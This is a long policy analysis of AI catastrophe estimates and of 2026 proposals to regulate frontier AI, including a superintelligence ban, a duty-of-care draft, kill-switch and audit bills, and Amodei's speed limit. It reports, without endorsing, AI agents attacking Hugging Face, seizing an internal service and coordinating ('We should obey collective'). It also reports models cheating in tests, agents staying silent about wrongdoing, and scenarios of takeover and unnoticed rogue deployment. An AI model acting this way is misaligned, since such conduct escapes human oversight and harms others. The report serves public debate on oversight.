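A figure like Hinton's is a personal probability, which expresses how strongly someone expects an event after weighing whatever they know. An insurer can estimate a house's chance of catching fire this year by counting fires in many similar houses, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. Researchers call their estimates for an AI catastrophe "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Hinton's own description of these numbers: "They're just giving you their gut feeling."

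Personal probabilities can still be accurate or inaccurate. If a forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them should happen. Cotra's habit of publishing and scoring her forecasts is useful because it allows this check. But the check works poorly for extinction, because nobody would be alive to score the forecast if it came true.

Estimates of the probability of doom span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Axios lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10 to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who now runs AMI Labs, considers the risk "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Averaging these estimates would be meaningless, partly because the people giving them do not all mean the same thing by doom.

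Surveys rely less on the opinions of a few famous people. In autumn 2023 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 5%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, different respondents saw different versions of the question, and one version produced a median of 10%. That version asked only about disasters caused by a failure to control AI, which cannot be more likely than AI disasters of every kind. Because different people answered each version, the results don't show that any individual was inconsistent, but they are a reason not to treat 5% as a precise figure.

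Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey. He declined because he thought many of the questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others like him declined too, the median estimate would be too high. AI Impacts replies that all versions of the question got similar answers. This suggests the wording made little difference, but it does not fully answer Dietterich's objection, because every version asked about something like extinction.

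The results of more recent surveys depend heavily on who answers and what they are asked. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential security gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They were leaders and thinkers in existential risk, so many of them work on the problem because they already consider it serious. By contrast, when a University College London survey asked AI researchers an open question about their worries, only 3% raised an apocalypse, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). Other answers included misinformation, job losses and surveillance. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can worry most about misinformation and still give extinction a 5% chance when asked.

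### Evidence on speed and on alignment

Two premises of the speakers' case, that AI is improving fast and that alignment training is unreliable, can be tested now.

To track the speed of AI progress, METR estimates the longest software tasks a model can complete at least half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. From 2019 to 2025 that length doubled a little less than twice a year. The estimate was about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra cautions in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that the true figure for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. Still, the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra raised her forecast for the end of 2026 from 24 hours to over 100, because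 ten months of rapid progress still lay ahead.

Other forecasters also shortened their timelines early in 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher raised their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved one forecaster's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. These forecasts are opinions about existing evidence rather than new evidence. Success on test tasks also does not always carry over to real work. In a METR trial that Cotra discussed in October 2025, software developers were slower with AI tools than without them, though she did not expect that to last.

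The evidence on alignment is more uneven. Training can greatly change a model's behaviour. Transluce, an AI evaluation lab, tested chatbots on 690,853 simulated users in distress. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, encouraged users' delusions in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 6%, according to Platformer. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack on Hugging Face, although it had fewer safeguards there and made up a small minority of the agents. This suggests that training works best on the behaviour developers set out to correct.

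In a recent study of hacking ability, Britain's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. METR's investigators searched the July records and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person to the wrongdoing, and none of those agents did. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that "no lab has a robust solution".

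Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the AI Security Institute, told the podcast host Tom Reed in June 2026 that the companies' plans for controlling superintelligence might work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. Those plans rely increasingly on using AI to check and improve AI. In Cotra's view, people can either check all of that work, which slows it down, or trust it, which gives AI systems the opportunity to take over.

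### Objections to the speakers' case

Some critics dismiss all talk of an AI apocalypse as hype, according to Axios, which doesn't name them. Others dismissed Coxon's warning the same way. Platformer attributes a more specific complaint to technology investors, who see the talk of a slowdown as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which the leading companies seek rules that protect them from competitors. That concern is a good reason to read any company's proposal carefully, but whether the danger is real doesn't depend on who profits from mentioning it. None of the three speakers sells AI models, and some of the same investors accept that "uncontrolled cyber swarms" are likely.

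Others, including Intelligibberish, object that concern about distant, speculative catastrophes draws money and attention away from harms that AI is already doing. Senators do have limited time, and any they spend on superintelligence is unavailable for issues such as surveillance. But the speakers have not ignored present harms. Hinton spent much of the Georgetown event on job losses, and Tegmark's safety standards would also cover chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves. A regulator able to keep dangerous products off the market could act on both kinds of harm, so the disagreement is mostly about priorities.

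The strongest objection is that nobody has shown how misbehaviour in tests would lead to a takeover. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, argues in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* that intelligence alone does not bring power: "You can’t just drop a superintelligent computer into military or government structures". Cotra's scenario offers an answer to this, because in it companies and governments bring AI into their own work, one useful task at a time.

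Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* also replies that sceptics once thought it would take magic to find billions of dollars' worth of computing power, or to make AI a thousand times larger, and that companies then did such things by ordinary means. Being wrong about those steps does not make the sceptics wrong about the rest. A takeover requires several things to happen in turn, and small differences of opinion about the chance of each one compound, so two reasonable people could look at the same events of July and reach very different estimates. If there are five steps and each has a 70% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has a chance of about 17%. At 40% a step, it is about 1%.

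### What would change minds

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that argument alone rarely settles these disputes, because each side has a ready explanation for the other's mistakes. Sceptics have seen many technologies that promised upheaval change the economy only gradually. People who expect rapid change have heard of many bottlenecks that slowed things down but didn't stop them. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said the two sides may want a similar pace. Cotra said that those who fear an upheaval within a year or so want to stretch that to ten, while those who want to speed AI up expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years and hope to cut that to 35.

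Cotra wants better measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. If companies automated most of their research and their models still improved at the same rate as before, there would be much less reason to fear a sudden leap, whereas a sharp acceleration would be hard for sceptics to dismiss.

The speakers should worry less about alignment if developers could train a model like OpenAI's prototype to behave well and outside researchers then failed to make it misbehave in unfamiliar situations, including ones it did not recognise as tests. Sceptics should worry more if agents kept themselves running inside a company for weeks despite its staff's efforts to remove them. Cotra's six-month forecast points to that second possibility, but it will be hard to check because a successful rogue deployment is one that nobody has noticed. A discovery would strongly support her forecast, but an absence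 of reports would mean little unless outsiders had been able to search the companies' systems.

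## Sanders's case for a pause and a ban on superintelligence

Sanders does not think Congress should wait for that evidence. On 23 September, a week after the briefing, he introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on the largest AI models and create a federal department to regulate them. Six months earlier, his main AI proposal had been to stop companies from building data centres, the buildings full of computers where AI models are trained and run.

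### From data centres to a ban

On 25 February 2026, Sanders told the Senate that the country was at the start of "the most profound technological revolution in world history" (Congressional Record, 2026). He introduced the data centre bill on 25 March, according to the Senate's official copy, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, planned a companion bill in the House, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, a news article on Sanders's website.

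The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would bar companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a long list of protections. AI products would need government approval as "safe and effective" before release, much as Hinton and Tegmark recommended in September. Workers would get a share of the wealth AI creates. New data centres could not raise household electricity bills or take public subsidies, and would have to provide union jobs. The bill would also stop exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws.

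The moratorium would have been a clumsy way to prevent loss of control, because companies could have gone on training more powerful models in the data centres they already had. A senator worried only about loss of control would also have had to accept a large part of Sanders's economic programme to support it. The bill quoted Hinton's 10 to 20% estimate of the risk of extinction ninth in a list of ten warnings, after several about jobs.

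The July attack on Hugging Face changed Sanders's emphasis, and on 10 August he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking them to pause AI development. In the letter, Sanders (2026) argued that the companies had reached the point at which they had promised to pause or stop. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause if its models outgrew its ability to follow its safety procedures. Meta had written in 2025 that it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce, and OpenAI had written that it would halt at a "critical" level of capability until it had strong safeguards.

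The letter did not prove that any company had broken its promise. Each company could judge for itself whether the condition in its promise had been met, and Sanders did not test the models against the companies' criteria. He relied on the summer's escapes, on researchers' use of AI to create new viruses, and on a remark by the head of the CIA that AI models were "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The letter's weakness is also a good argument for legislation, because a promise that only the company can interpret gives the public little protection. Sanders ended the letter by warning the executives that if they did not act, he and his Senate colleagues would.

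OpenAI had slowed the release of its Astra model the week before, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). It released Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quoted messages OpenAI's agents had sent one another in July, including "We should obey collective". Casar said advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck".

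### What the September bill would do

The bill would outlaw any system that fits either of its two definitions of superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the first covers AI that outperforms human thinking in "most domains or tasks". The second covers AI that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

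The sponsors had narrowed the first definition since the announcement. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, also included systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That would have covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI about as capable as people at most mental work. Astra went on sale the same day, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as AGI, Axios reported. The original wording could therefore have outlawed it.

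The bill would also ban AI systems that have any of six traits it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the ability to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for an internal test like OpenAI's in July.

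The pause covers "advanced AI", which the bill defines by the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. Reaching that threshold would take about 12 days on 10,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs.

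The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Congress would not have to vote again, and no scientist would have to certify that anyone had solved alignment. A president could therefore shorten the pause by quickly filling the department with officials who favoured weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

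After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it. The department would also monitor models for dangerous capabilities at every stage and supervise the removal of any it found. If a company built a superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise its destruction.

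People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this penalty to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter.

### Who would decide that a model had crossed the line

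The department would enforce the ban, with scientific and technical advice from a board of AI experts. The definition of superintelligence includes no exam, benchmark or score, so officials would have to choose the test.

The result could depend on which tasks officials choose and whom they compare the AI with, because "most domains or tasks" doesn't specify a list and "human" could mean the average adult or the leading expert. If officials compared today's best models with an average adult across university subjects, the models would win in nearly all of them. The same models would probably fall short if officials compared them with the leading expert in each field and added tasks such as running a business for a year.

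The other definition is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity. Officials would have to infer this from narrower abilities, such as hacking or designing a virus. They would also have to decide what counts as one system. None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face was very dangerous alone, but together they could do things that no single agent could.

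In a criminal case, a jury rather than the department would decide whether the defendant's model met the definition. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it did, and each side could call experts who disagreed about what human performance is.

### Sanders's reasons

Sanders gives four main reasons for acting: economic power, jobs, democracy and human survival. He often treats economic power as the root of the other three. On 3 September he said that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" could not be left to determine humanity's future. He objects partly to who makes the decisions, an objection that would stand even if they built AI safely. When he unveiled the bill, he compared the companies to a driver racing towards a cliff who needs to "hit the brakes" rather than just ease off the accelerator.

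Sanders's office warned in an October 2025 report that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, according to Gioino's *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026). That would be more than half the jobs in the country. In June 2026, Sanders proposed a public fund that would own part of the largest AI companies and pay Americans $1,000 a year. A one-time tax on the companies' stock would finance the fund.

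The fund could weaken support for a pause, because people who received a yearly payment from AI companies would have a reason to want those companies to grow. But the payments could also make a pause easier to defend, since the public would already share in the industry's gains.

Roll Call reports that Sanders told journalists AI could endanger democratic institutions and the global financial system. He has also attacked the political influence of technology companies, which he says spend hundreds of millions of dollars on campaign contributions and lobbying.

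Sanders accepts the argument by Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra that losing control of AI could threaten human survival. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" he told the Associated Press in an interview (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Some AI company employees agree with him. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

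These reasons do not all support the same policy. A pause on training new models would not stop employers from replacing workers with existing models, and a public fund would not keep an AI system under control. The ban on superintelligence would serve several of Sanders's aims, because a system that beats people at most mental tasks could do most office jobs, and whoever controlled it would have enormous economic power. Someone who doubts that AI could kill everyone might still support the ban for those reasons.

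### "Rather be safe than sorry"

Sanders made his fullest case in the Senate on 2 December, when he called AI a "national emergency". The phrase had no legal effect, because only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Before the speech, Curi's *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (2026) described it as part of a political strategy centred on human survival and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders told senators that Congress was letting a product that might wipe out humanity go ahead "without even the most basic safeguards", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

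He also conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced and that AI might turn out well, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (full passage in Giella (2026), *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). This is a precautionary argument, which holds that a serious enough danger can justify action before anyone has proved it.

A pause would also have downsides. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a one-year pause delays new medicines and 8 million people die as a result. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The pause then prevents more deaths than it causes, on average, if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points (8 million divided by 8 billion).

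The pause would have to reduce the risk only slightly to save more lives than it loses. If the risk without a pause is 10%, lowering it to just under 9.9% would be enough. Lowering it to 9% would save 80 million lives on average, ten times as many as the pause loses. If future generations are counted, an even smaller reduction would do. Sanders therefore doesn't need Hinton's estimate to be right. On these assumptions, a senator who puts the risk at 1% could still support the pause, but one who puts it at 0.05% could not, because even removing the whole risk would save only 4 million lives on average.

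But if the pause has no effect on the risk, it leads to 8 million deaths with no benefit to offset them. If it raises the risk from 10% to 11%, for example because a less careful developer takes the lead, the average loss is 88 million lives. The size of the danger can't settle the matter in these cases, because a bigger catastrophe increases the benefit of a helpful pause and the harm of a harmful one equally.

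The argument depends on whether a pause would lower the risk, and there is some reason to think it would. OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some training over the summer to improve their safeguards, which suggests they thought the extra time would help. A pause would help less if Pachocki is right that safety researchers need more powerful AI to make progress, or if Chinese companies carried on during an American pause. Under the bill, companies could also restart with the same risk as before if the department is staffed and the rules are written before anyone has learned how to control more capable models. Strict rules would prevent this, but the bill leaves most of the rules to the department.

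The precautionary argument is harder to make for a permanent ban than for a pause, because a ban would give up whatever only superintelligence could provide, rather than just delay AI's benefits. The data centre bill had quoted a statement by Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others that called for a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be built safely, along with public support. Sanders's ban has no such condition. A later Congress could repeal it, but a ban that included a condition for ending it would fit "safe than sorry" better, because it would end once people had good reason to feel safe.

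### The alliance with Steve Bannon

On 15 September, the day before the briefing, Sanders spoke in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation. Steve Bannon, who ran Trump's 2016 campaign in its final months, also took part, although Sanders has spent much of his career fighting for policies that Trump's party opposes.

Sanders and Bannon had already united in opposing data centres. Both distrust large technology companies and believe that a few rich men should not make such large decisions for everyone else. Bannon can also reach an audience that Sanders cannot, including many Trump supporters. A Republican senator who wants to restrain AI might worry less about a primary challenge if Bannon is also calling for restraint.

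Sanders and Bannon differ on what the government should do, which limits their agreement. Sanders wants a new Cabinet department with power over an entire industry. In 2017 Bannon named the "deconstruction of the administrative state" as one of the Trump administration's main aims. He could support a ban on superintelligence and still object to the department that would enforce it.

China may divide Sanders and Bannon more. Sanders's bill tells the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements against superintelligence, and he has urged Trump to negotiate limits with China's president, Xi Jinping. He points out that Ronald Reagan, whom he calls an "arch-conservative", made a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Bannon has campaigned for years for confrontation with the Chinese Communist Party. The day before the bill came out, Trump told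 the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and Bannon's movement has long used "globalist" as a term of abuse. That movement would find a ban only in the United States easier to accept, but Sanders thinks the danger ultimately requires cooperation with China.

### Can a law define superintelligence?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for any harm they had done. This is true, but the law already forbids people to keep plutonium or nerve gas at home, whether or not they have hurt anyone. If the speakers are right about loss of control, waiting until a superintelligence had caused harm would defeat the purpose of the ban.

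Reason's criticism of the list of precursor traits is more persuasive. When they introduced the bill, Sanders and Casar said that today's models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both traits are on their list, and a system with even one of them would be illegal. By the sponsors' description, the bill would outlaw leading models that companies already use. The wording on deception has a similar problem, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one.

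That would make the rest of the bill hard to understand. The temporary pause is meant to let companies resume under a charter, but they could not resume if the ban on precursor traits had already made their best models illegal. The department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities partly solves this, because a company might remove the trait and then apply for approval. This could work for some capabilities, but it would be much harder to remove a model's ability to help with AI research without also making it worse at programming and mathematics.

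Casar has started to talk about a smaller bill. According to Reason, he said in an interview released on 11 November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, would be an important priority in the new Congress. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

A narrower bill would also need to define how much acceleration is too much, because AI already speeds up AI research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research explained most of the acceleration. It is not obvious whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but METR can at least measure it, while nobody can measure the ability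 to destroy humanity.

The best reply to the definition problem is that regulators routinely work with vague standards. Congress told the FDA to approve only safe drugs and let experts apply that standard case by case, rather than listing every safe drug itself. Another Senate bill from 2025, S. 2938, shows how a law on AI could stay up to date. According to the bill tracker Congress Docket, it sets a training threshold of 10^26 operations for advanced AI but allows the Secretary of Energy to propose a different definition for Congress to approve.

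Vagueness is a bigger problem when a law carries prison sentences. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not fairly warn people what it forbids, and an engineer could reasonably ask how she was meant to know that her model had surpassed "most" human abilities. Sanders and Casar could keep the broad definition for deciding which models need approval, and reserve prison for clearer offences that a prosecutor could prove without defining intelligence, such as training a model above the computing threshold without a charter or lying to the department about test results.

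The sweeping penalties and new department also go further than some allies want. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, declined to endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach".

### Can anyone enforce it?

The training threshold is the easiest part of the bill to enforce. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of them in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could find these sites, and a charter would give them a legal right to see the records.

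Computation is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding more efficient methods, so a dangerous model that needs 10^25 operations today might need only a tenth as many in a few years. A company can also make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or letting it work for longer. The definitions based on ability are meant to catch such systems, but they depend on testing, and developers do not always know what their own models are doing. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach, according to Sanders's office, and a regulator who relied on company reports would have learned of it even later.

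The comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly useful. Every new bomb needs more enriched uranium, which takes large plants and rare material to produce. A trained model is a set of files, so anyone who steals one can make any number of copies. But running a frontier model takes expensive hardware, and running thousands of copies takes far more, so inspectors could look for that hardware even after a theft.

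The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Reason objects to this, and it could make engineers nervous. In criminal law, though, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. An engineer who made an honest mistake would not normally qualify, but an executive who read a warning about escaping agents and ordered the test to continue might. The threat of prison would probably influence executives more than a fine would, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay almost any fine. The threat could also discourage staff from putting warnings in writing, so the law would need to protect people who report problems.

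Imperfect enforcement could still be useful. If the law stopped the few companies able to train the largest models, it would slow the development of frontier AI in the United States, even if a small group elsewhere broke the rules. That would satisfy the precautionary argument in the near term, provided less careful companies abroad did not replace the ones that stopped.

### Does economic populism cost votes?

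Another objection is that Sanders may lose votes for AI safety measures if he makes them part of his economic programme. Some senators who fear losing control of AI do not want a tax on AI companies' stock, union rules for data centres or speeches about oligarchs.

The data centre bill was open to this criticism because it made its economic demands a condition for ending the moratorium. The September bill is less open to it, because ending its pause would not require a law on jobs or wealth. Sanders put the public fund in a separate bill, so a senator could vote for one and against the other. In his speeches, however, he has made the economic and safety arguments together. On 2 December he warned about the loss of "many millions of jobs" as well as the danger to humanity.

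In Sanders's defence, the economic message reaches people who would not otherwise think about superintelligence. Voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in November, Giella reports, and in a Gallup poll 70% of Americans opposed the construction of AI data centres in their area. Sanders called the ballot results "an unmistakable message", but they don't clearly show support for his ban, because people can vote against a noisy building that may raise electricity bills without having any view on superintelligence. In a more relevant Politico poll that Giella also cites, about two in three Americans thought there was at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, though people can see that risk without supporting prison sentences for those who create it.

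The populist message probably helps Sanders more with voters than with the Republican senators whose support he would need. Casar seems to take a similar view, since he argued for the skinny bill partly because it might win some Republican votes. The full bill has not advanced since September, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January.

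## The case for a narrower federal safety law

Several members of Congress want binding safety rules for AI without a pause or a ban. In September 2026 three senators were negotiating the most prominent bill of this kind: Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat; Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee; and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Thune's involvement mattered because the majority leader largely decides which bills the Senate votes on. No text of the bill is known to be public, so descriptions of it rely on the senators' statements and what aides and lobbyists told reporters.

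### The Senate draft

*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the draft would give developers of the most capable models a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, for example, and courts judge whether a driver met it by considering what a sensible driver would have done. In July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. A court might find that unreasonable even if no regulation mentioned such a case.

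*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. The government could also block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how far this power would go, and Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

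The senators described the bill's scope in different ways. Cruz said it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar spoke more broadly of "the greatest risks posed by AI models". Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to check whether models could help people build weapons or enable sophisticated cyberattacks. None of them mentioned loss of control, the danger that Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra stress. A broad definition of "catastrophic risks" could include it, but one based on Cruz's wording would leave it out.

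The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks, a restriction known as preemption. California had just passed two laws that broad preemption might override. LaCasse reports that one provides for independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models and the other creates a register of AI auditors.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the draft by 10 September, and that sources thought the senators might introduce it the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go, in which Cantwell had aired her concerns publicly. By 29 September the talks were at a standstill, according to Cruz and Klobuchar in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall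 out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that any markup, when a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

The news service Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report from Punchbowl News that the senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic could have found the bill too strict or too weak, since it has publicly asked for stricter rules in some areas and for limits on preemption. By early December, there was still no sign that the senators had introduced the bill or formally abandoned it.

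### Two House bills

House members proposed two bills within days of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", where the model takes a risky action its developer did not intend.

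The other bill came from a bipartisan group of six members. It would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors and create a new post to oversee AI security.

The July attack seems to fit the definition in the Kill Switch Act, but a shutdown order would have come too late, because Hugging Face had cut the agents off before OpenAI knew they were its own. John Kennedy's kill-switch bill in the Senate has the same weakness. It would leave the switch in the company's hands, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). OpenAI could already stop its own test, but it didn't know in time that it needed to.

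An audit might have done more. OpenAI's staff had found warning signs before the attack, and an auditor who saw the same records could have asked why the tests were continuing. The Senate draft's power to block releases would not have affected an internal test, and the duty of care could have helped only if it covered internal tests as well as finished products.

### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed closer oversight of AI companies. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a broader law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test and audit them, and give independent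 evaluators the kind of access employees have. The government could block training it considered too risky.

Amodei also wants a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he thinks models cannot yet build their successors without people but may soon be able to.

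If AI became so good at research that a company could train each new model in almost no time, a 90-day wait would still limit the company to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would allow 26. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. But 14 days would be a weak limit in the situation that worries him most. The Straits Times interprets the gap between his recommendation and his company's practice as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. A law would relieve some of that pressure, because competitors would have to wait too.

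The rule would need a careful definition of "much stronger", because otherwise a company could split one large advance into several small ones, none of which triggered the wait. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so the limit would slow progress without stopping it.

Amodei opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. The third matters most, because neither the benefits nor the race would justify building a system that people could not control. He seems to accept this, since he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build AI safely.

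Amodei offers little evidence on that point. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices people make, and that the right choices can make it "very small". The first claim is plausible but doesn't establish the second, because the right choice might be a long pause. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. Hubinger, one of Amodei's safety leads, had already admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

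### How the proposals differ

| Proposal | What triggers the rule | Who decides | What the government could stop | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Large-scale training, broadly superhuman ability or a listed dangerous trait | A new federal department, and juries in criminal cases | Development, possession, funding and use | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |
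| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune (draft) | Catastrophic risk from a highly capable model | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | Release | None reported |
| Lieu and Moran | A risky action the developer did not intend | Department of Homeland Security | Continued operation of the model | None reported |
| House audit bill | Being among the most powerful models | Auditors accredited by the Commerce Department | Nothing reported beyond the audit requirement | None reported |
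| Amodei | Risky training, or a much stronger model | The government, informed by outside evaluators | Training, and early use in building the next model | None reported |

The proposals would apply at different stages. Sanders and Casar would stop anyone from building the most advanced systems. Amodei's rules would begin during development, the Senate draft would allow a model to be blocked at release, and the Lieu and Moran bill would apply after something had gone wrong. Acting earlier is generally better for preventing loss of control, because a model that could escape might do so during testing.

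Sanders and Amodei are closer than their disagreement over a pause suggests. A government that could block any training it considered too risky could impose much of a pause without a new law. The two plans differ mainly in what happens if officials do nothing. Companies could not resume large-scale training under Sanders's bill, but they could continue it under Amodei's proposal. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore delay AI under the bill and let risky training through under the proposal.

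The lack of reported penalties matters less for the power to block a release than for a duty of care. A company that could not sell its new model would lose revenue, so the power to block a release has some force without a fine. A duty of care would have little force unless the government could punish a breach or victims could sue.

### Why Congress might choose the narrow route

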